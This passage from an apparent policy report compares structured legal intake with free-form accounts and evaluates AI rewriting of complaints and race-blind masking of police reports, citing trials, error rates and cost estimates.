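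None of these studies measured whether an AI interviewer helps real people who tell their stories badly. Such people might misunderstand a question, give a one-word answer or give up, which simulated clients rarely do unless researchers program them to.

### What could go wrong?

Fixed questions can miss unusual cases. Steenhuis and Harvey describe a woman who told a new lawyer that someone was harming her with a voodoo doll. No sensible form would include a question about that. The lawyer kept asking questions, learned that a housemate was threatening her with violence, and helped her get a restraining order.

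A free account does not always reveal the danger, though. In one of the Oregon scenarios, a woman says only that she wants to separate from her partner. She doesn't mention that he has cut off her access to money, which makes it a domestic violence case. Steenhuis and Harvey found that their tool brought out such facts inconsistently, and they suggest adding set screening questions in some areas of law. People often won't volunteer that they are being abused, so an interviewer shouldn't have to think of the question each time.

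Long forms may put off the people they should help. Research that Steenhuis and Harvey cite on court triage tools found that users struggled with legal terms and didn't know how the court would use their answers, which led some to hesitate or lose interest. Suppose that 100 tenants have a signed inventory and 50 would mention it in a letter. With a long form, 30 give up and 90% of the other 70 report the inventory. The court learns of 63 inventories instead of 50, so the form looks like a success. But if most of the 30 are people who find forms hardest, the form has shut out those who most needed it, and the court's win rates won't include them because they never filed.

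The best response is probably to ask fewer questions. A guided interview can skip questions that earlier answers make irrelevant, and a court can offer phone help to anyone who gets stuck. Courts should also record how many people abandon the form and at which question.

Leading questions can add invented facts to a person's account. "The burn was already there, wasn't it?" suggests the answer, while "What was the worktop like when you moved in?" doesn't. Lauritsen and Westermann, who propose using leading questions to help people draft their statements, acknowledge that critics may call this "coaching the witness". They found no invented facts in their 15 documents, but they didn't count details as invented if they followed naturally from what the person had said, such as financial loss after losing a laptop, so a litigant could sign a statement about a loss she never mentioned.

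Even a neutral question can show a dishonest person what would help her case. This is a greater risk in asylum cases, where few documents exist to check an answer against, than in the deposit case, where a list that the landlord also signed is hard to forge. Interviewers can reduce the risk by starting with open questions and recording which facts came up only after a prompt. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes a prototype for a Californian legal aid office that would give staff the full transcript along with the AI's summary, so they could see what the client said and what the AI asked. The office had not yet piloted it.

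### Being heard

People also value telling their story in their own words. Grieshofer notes that litigants in England and Wales come to court expecting to do this, find that the hearing allows very little time for it, and often leave feeling unheard.

Psychologists call the chance to speak "voice" and study it as part of procedural justice, the fairness of the process used to reach a decision. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley let some students give their views before the experimenter set them a work target, let others speak only afterwards, when it could make no difference, and gave the rest no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those with no say did.

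This is a good reason to keep a free-form account, but it also makes people's satisfaction a poor measure of whether a procedure works. A court could let people talk for as long as they like, get good survey results, and still never find out about the inventory.

Thorough questioning needn't make people feel less heard. The psychiatrists who played patients rated the trained model higher than the untrained one on empathy and on encouraging them to take part, even though its interviews were much longer. But real patients in distress may be less willing to sit through a long interview than psychiatrists playing a role.

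### When to start with a form

A fixed form works best when everyone knows which rule applies, the rule depends on a few facts, and someone can check the answers. Deposit disputes mostly fit this description, as do the income and residence tests for benefits or legal aid. In these cases, an open-ended account adds little that the form's final "anything else" box wouldn't capture, and a court that starts with such an account needlessly gives good storytellers an advantage.

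People should speak freely first when nobody yet knows what kind of case it is, or when the order and details of events matter. This covers asylum claims, psychiatric assessments, applications for protection from violence and most first calls to a lawyer. The interviewer should then ask a set list of questions, including sensitive ones that the account didn't seem to call for.

Many cases need both fixed questions and free description. The Missouri tool and the Californian prototype use fixed questions for basic eligibility and let people describe the housing problem in their own words. A deposit form could do the same, and refer a tenant to a person if she writes in the last box that her landlord has also changed the locks.

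## Does rewriting every account in one standard style make decisions fairer?

Rewriting every account in one standard style can shrink average gaps between groups, but not reliably. In the main trial, it nearly removed two small gaps in one AI system and reversed two in another. It didn't make either system's individual decisions more consistent, and it can't supply a fact that the person never gave.

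This remedy, called style standardisation, targets the style effect, whereas structured intake mainly targets missing facts. Before anyone judges the accounts, an AI model rewrites each one under instructions to keep the facts. For example, the tenant with the burnt worktop wrote, "That burn was already there. Its on the list we both signed 3 March, number 14." A model might turn this into "The burn was present before the tenancy began. It is item 14 on a list that both parties signed on 3 March." A better writer's claim would come out in much the same style, so the decider could no longer favour her for her prose. In the invented figures, this would remove the 4 points of the gap that came from wording.

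The other 36 points would remain. If the tenant wrote only "That burn was already there and he knows it", the model can tidy her grammar, but it can't cite an inventory she didn't mention. The tidier version might even hurt her, because a reader may be less likely to suspect that a neat, official-sounding claim is missing something.

### Three versions of the remedy

| Method | What the decider sees | How a fact can go missing or appear |
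|---|---|---|
| One rewrite | One plain version of the account | The model drops a remark that seems irrelevant, or turns "I think it was March" into "in March" |
| Several rewrites | Versions in different styles, each judged separately, with the results averaged | One bad rewrite affects only part of the result, but a fact that every version drops has no effect at all |
| Fact table | Set columns, such as date, event and evidence | A fact has no column to go in, or the model fills an empty cell with a guess |

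A rewrite can also add a claim by joining two sentences. "He shouted at me. I left the flat" might become "The tenant left because the landlord shouted at her", though she never said why she left.

The fact table's one real advantage is that an empty cell under "evidence" is easy to notice, so someone can ask the tenant whether she has any. Its main weakness is that it can lose the connections between events. In the invented asylum interview, the man with the burned hand linked the brother's abduction to the threat at the shop, but a table with one row per event could easily leave him out.

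### A trial with 18,000 complaints

Priest tested the first two methods on 500 of the consumer complaints, each written in the same 36 styles as before. GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 18,000 texts in a plain, neutral, polite and chronological style, then decided on the remedies. It also rewrote them in a formal business style and a simple everyday style, so Priest could average the decisions over three styles. Priest fixed the hypotheses and the analysis code before the rewriting started.

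The table shows how much better the favoured style did when GPT-4o-mini decided, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 2 (money).

| Gap | As written | One style | Three styles averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| College-educated over high-school | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| High over low status | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| Older over younger | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

With one style, the education gap fell by 94% and the status gap by 87%. The age gap wasn't clearly different from zero to begin with.

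The improvement looks smaller if we count only awards of money. The education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points, but the status gap fell by only about half, from 0.80 to 0.42. Neither remaining gap is clearly different from zero. Priest repeated the comparison on 100 of the complaints, with new decisions all made on one day, but this sample was too small to confirm either reduction.

The same rewrites didn't make Jev, the system that gives a probability for each remedy, any fairer. Before standardisation, Jev slightly favoured older styles (by 0.015) and college-educated ones (by 0.008). Afterwards it favoured younger styles (by 0.012) and high-school ones (by 0.007), so the gaps were about as large but in the opposite direction. Averaging over three styles instead left all three of Jev's gaps within 0.001 of zero.

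One possible explanation for the reversal, which nobody has tested, is that the rewriting removed some signs of the original style and left others. The writer's supposed background accounted for 55% of the variation in grammar between versions of a complaint before the rewriting and 4% afterwards. Its share of the variation in vocabulary fell only from 72% to 32%. Suppose good grammar slightly helps a complaint with Jev and elaborate vocabulary slightly hurts it. A college-educated style might then gain more from its grammar than it loses from its vocabulary. If a rewrite equalises the grammar but leaves some of the vocabulary, only the disadvantage remains and the gap changes direction.

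### Individual decisions stay unstable

Standardisation did little for people whose result depends on which wording they happen to use. On the same 0–2 scale, the average difference between two versions of a complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138 for GPT-4o-mini after rewriting, a drop that could be due to chance. For Jev, it was 0.084 before and 0.085 after. Priest's explanation is that a standardising rewrite is itself a rewording, so two versions of a complaint become two slightly different plain versions, and the decision still depends on the small differences between them.

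Averaging over three styles reduced these differences by 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev. Some of that reduction would occur even if the style never changed, because an average of three decisions varies less than a single decision. Using three styles also made little difference to who got paid. When Priest used a majority vote over them, the chance that two versions got different money decisions fell from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev. Among 100,000 complainants, that is 400 to 500 fewer people whose result depends on which of two versions they sent, though the reduction for GPT-4o-mini may not be real.

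One rewrite is cheap, since it takes about as much computing as the decision itself. Using three styles triples the cost.

### Did the rewrites keep the facts?

The important facts seem to have survived the rewriting. Priest also standardised the complaints in which GPT-4o-mini had added a documented bank error or made the problem the writer's own fault. The difference in outcome between the two kinds was afterwards 96% to 102% of its original size, depending on the system and the number of styles. But those facts were very prominent, and a model that never drops a documented bank error could still drop a tenant's single mention of a list.

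The check for smaller changes was less reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 examined 150 of the standardised texts for changes that could reasonably affect the remedy. At least one model flagged 6.5%, and both flagged only 0.2%. Among the rewrites that imitated different kinds of writer, at least one model flagged 13.2%.

At a rate of 6.5%, rewriting 100,000 complaints would produce 6,500 texts with flagged changes. Most of these changes probably wouldn't alter the decision, and some of the flags are probably wrong. But the benefit is also small, since for GPT-4o-mini the education gap in money awards would shrink by about 490 people. If one in ten of the flagged changes altered a decision, rewriting would change 650 results by mistake, which is more than the reduction in the gap.

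Real complaints may also be harder to rewrite faithfully than GPT-4o-mini's imitations of them. A complaint that uses "he" for three different men gives a model many more chances to make mistakes.

### How AI editing changes meaning

Other research gives more reason to worry. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, and 27 of those used it to write much of the text. These heavy users' essays contained half as many pronouns as essays by people without AI, and impersonal prose replaced arguments from the writer's own experience. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users. Participants with access chose how much to use the AI, so those with weaker opinions may simply have relied on it more.

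The second experiment is more relevant because the models edited finished work. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three models revise them. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America wasn't ready. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed the word "perhaps".

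These results probably overstate how much rewriting would change a complaint. The models received an expert's suggestions for improving each essay along with the instruction to change little, and the suggestions arguably prompted some of the larger changes. Priest's instructions were much stricter about preserving every claim and how certain it was. The essays also gained emotional words, while Priest's standardised complaints became less emotional, so the instructions evidently matter a lot. The grammar example is still worrying, because a model reversed an argument while doing one of the simplest editing jobs.

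### When the account is the evidence

A bank complaint mostly refers to evidence that exists elsewhere, so if a rewrite gets the date of a charge wrong, the bank's records will show the right one. But in many asylum claims, the applicant's account is most of the evidence, so changing the account changes the evidence.

Suppose an applicant says, "I heard shouting, then I saw two of them pull my brother into a van." An impersonal version might read, "The applicant's brother was taken away in a vehicle by two men." The event is the same, but the decider can no longer tell that the applicant was there. Finnish officials often rejected accounts because they seemed to lack personal experience, and rewriting every account this way would make them all seem to lack it.

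A decider who knew that a model had rewritten all the accounts might stop holding an account's style against anyone. The decider would then treat good and bad storytellers more equally, but would also lose a modestly useful way to tell true accounts from false ones. Some genuine refugees could be worse off as a result, particularly those with no documents.

Rewriting can also remove signs that a person needs help. Priest notes that some regulators expect firms to recognise distress as a sign that a customer is vulnerable. The Danish caseworkers responded to descriptions of psychological strain. A rewrite might turn "I can't sleep and I'm sick every morning before I go in" into "The client reports difficulty with the placement", which would probably get less of a response.

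### Masking race in police reports

Prosecutors in California already use a related remedy. They decide whether to charge a suspect after reading a police report in which software has hidden signs of race.

*Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) describes the original pilot at a large American district attorney's office. The software replaced names, places and physical descriptions with labels such as "[Victim 1]" and "[neighborhood]", but left the other wording unchanged. A prosecutor read the masked report and recorded a preliminary decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor read the full file, made the final decision, and explained in writing if it differed from the first.

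In a pilot of just over 400 reviews, masking made no clear difference to charging rates. After adjusting for differences between the cases, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated that the odds of a charge were 0.9 times as high with masking, but anything from 0.6 to 1.4 was plausible. They had also found little sign of racial bias in the office's earlier decisions, so masking had little to correct. The pilot mainly shows that an office can run such a system.

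In their preliminary decisions, based on the masked reports, prosecutors wanted to charge 68% of the suspects, but they eventually charged 57%. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may be harsher towards people identified only by labels. The prosecutors may also have expected the full file to contain more incriminating evidence, or have leaned towards charging when they were unsure. If the first explanation is right, removing the personal voice from a welfare claim or an asylum account could make decision-makers less generous to everyone.

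California has required masked review statewide since January 2025. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated bc2, a newer tool they built on GPT-4.1. Prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In a test on 1,067 police reports, 3.3% of the narratives still contained something the law required the tool to hide. The first version missed at least one of its targets, which also include locations, in 30.0% of narratives. That rate fell to 6.7% after testing exposed problems such as abbreviations like "B/M" for a Black man.

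Reports can still contain clues to a suspect's race after the obvious signs are hidden. Walia and colleagues estimated how often a model, given two reports from the same county, could pick out the one about a non-white suspect.

| Information available | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Full report | 82% |
| Report with what state law requires hidden | 70% |
| Report with everything that bc2 targets hidden | 63% |
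| Only basic facts, such as the alleged offence | 53% |

The last three figures assume that the masking misses nothing. Any clues it does miss could matter, like the vocabulary that survived Priest's rewriting, because several weak clues can together reveal what a tool was supposed to hide.

Walia and colleagues left quotations in dialect unchanged because the prosecutor needs to know what a witness actually said. Masking therefore does nothing about prejudice against the way a witness speaks, which style standardisation is meant to address. But masking damages the evidence much less than rewriting does, because it leaves a visible label wherever something is missing, while a rewritten account leaves gaps unmarked.

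A masked report is also easier to check automatically than a rewritten one. If more than about 10% of the characters have changed, apart from the labels, bc2 rejects the result and tries again. That limit is loose enough that a model could delete the word "not" without exceeding it. Even this check wouldn't work on a standardising rewrite, which is supposed to change most of the words. Ordinary software can still compare the amounts and dates in the two versions.

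Nobody has published good evidence on whether masking makes charging fairer. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2023) registered a randomised trial, also called *Blind Justice*, with about 49,000 planned cases at five sites. It would measure racial gaps, overall charging rates and the extra time prosecutors need. Walia and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that a trial of race-blind charging had recently ended, but gave no results. Even with 49,000 cases, the registered trial had only about an 81% chance of detecting the effect if masking removed nine tenths of a gap of 2.75 percentage points. Testing style standardisation on human deciders could need even more cases, because the style gaps in Priest's complaints were all under one point.

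Critics also doubt that charging is the right place to intervene. *Seven Months In, Race-Blind Charging Faces Test In Calif* (Poggio, 2025) quotes public defenders who say the bias comes earlier, when police decide whom to stop and arrest. Standardising style has a similar weakness, because an interviewer may have cut a poor storyteller short before a model rewrites the account.

### Safeguards and their costs

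An office that standardises accounts should keep the originals. Storing them costs almost nothing, but reading them takes time. Priest recommends using the standardised text only for the automated decision and giving human reviewers the original. That protects the evidence, but it exposes reviewers to the writing style the office was trying to hide. The prosecutors' two-stage procedure is a reasonable compromise, because the decision-maker must explain any change made after seeing the original.

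Masked review takes longer because it requires reading each case twice. According to Poggio, district attorneys told Chohlas-Wood's team that it added about 20% to the time spent on a case, though this evidence is anecdotal. San Francisco estimated that it needed $1.4 million and about seven more staff. The Commission on State Mandates' *Race-Blind Charging, 24-TC-07* (2026) approved a claim by Sacramento and two counties over the mandate, which presumably lets them recover some of their costs from the state.

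The office can also show the rewrite to the person who wrote the account. Only the tenant knows whether "the landlord was informed" is what she meant by "he knows it". But this causes delay, and the weakest writers may also find it hardest to spot a subtle change in formal prose. Their approval may also be weak evidence that the rewrite is faithful. In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, heavy AI users said their essays were less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people who had written without AI were with theirs. Asking a few specific questions would probably work better than asking for approval of the whole text. "Did you both sign the list on 3 March?" is easy to answer, and a wrong date would stand out.

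A third safeguard is to have the tool decide on both the original and the rewrite, and send the case to a person when the results differ. If they differed as often as two versions of a complaint did in Priest's trial, an office with 100,000 complaints would have to review about 4,000 by hand. The comparison would catch many cases where the rewrite had changed an important fact, and some where the wording alone had made the difference.

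Finally, each office has to test the rewriting together with the tool that makes its decisions. GPT-4o-mini and Jev judged identical rewrites, yet an office using Jev that relied on the GPT-4o-mini results would have reversed Jev's gaps without knowing it. Such a test needs a lot of material: Priest's test used 55,800 rewrites, and the repeat with 100 complaints in 36 styles was too small to give a clear answer. The computing is inexpensive, but someone also has to check a sample of rewrites against the originals.
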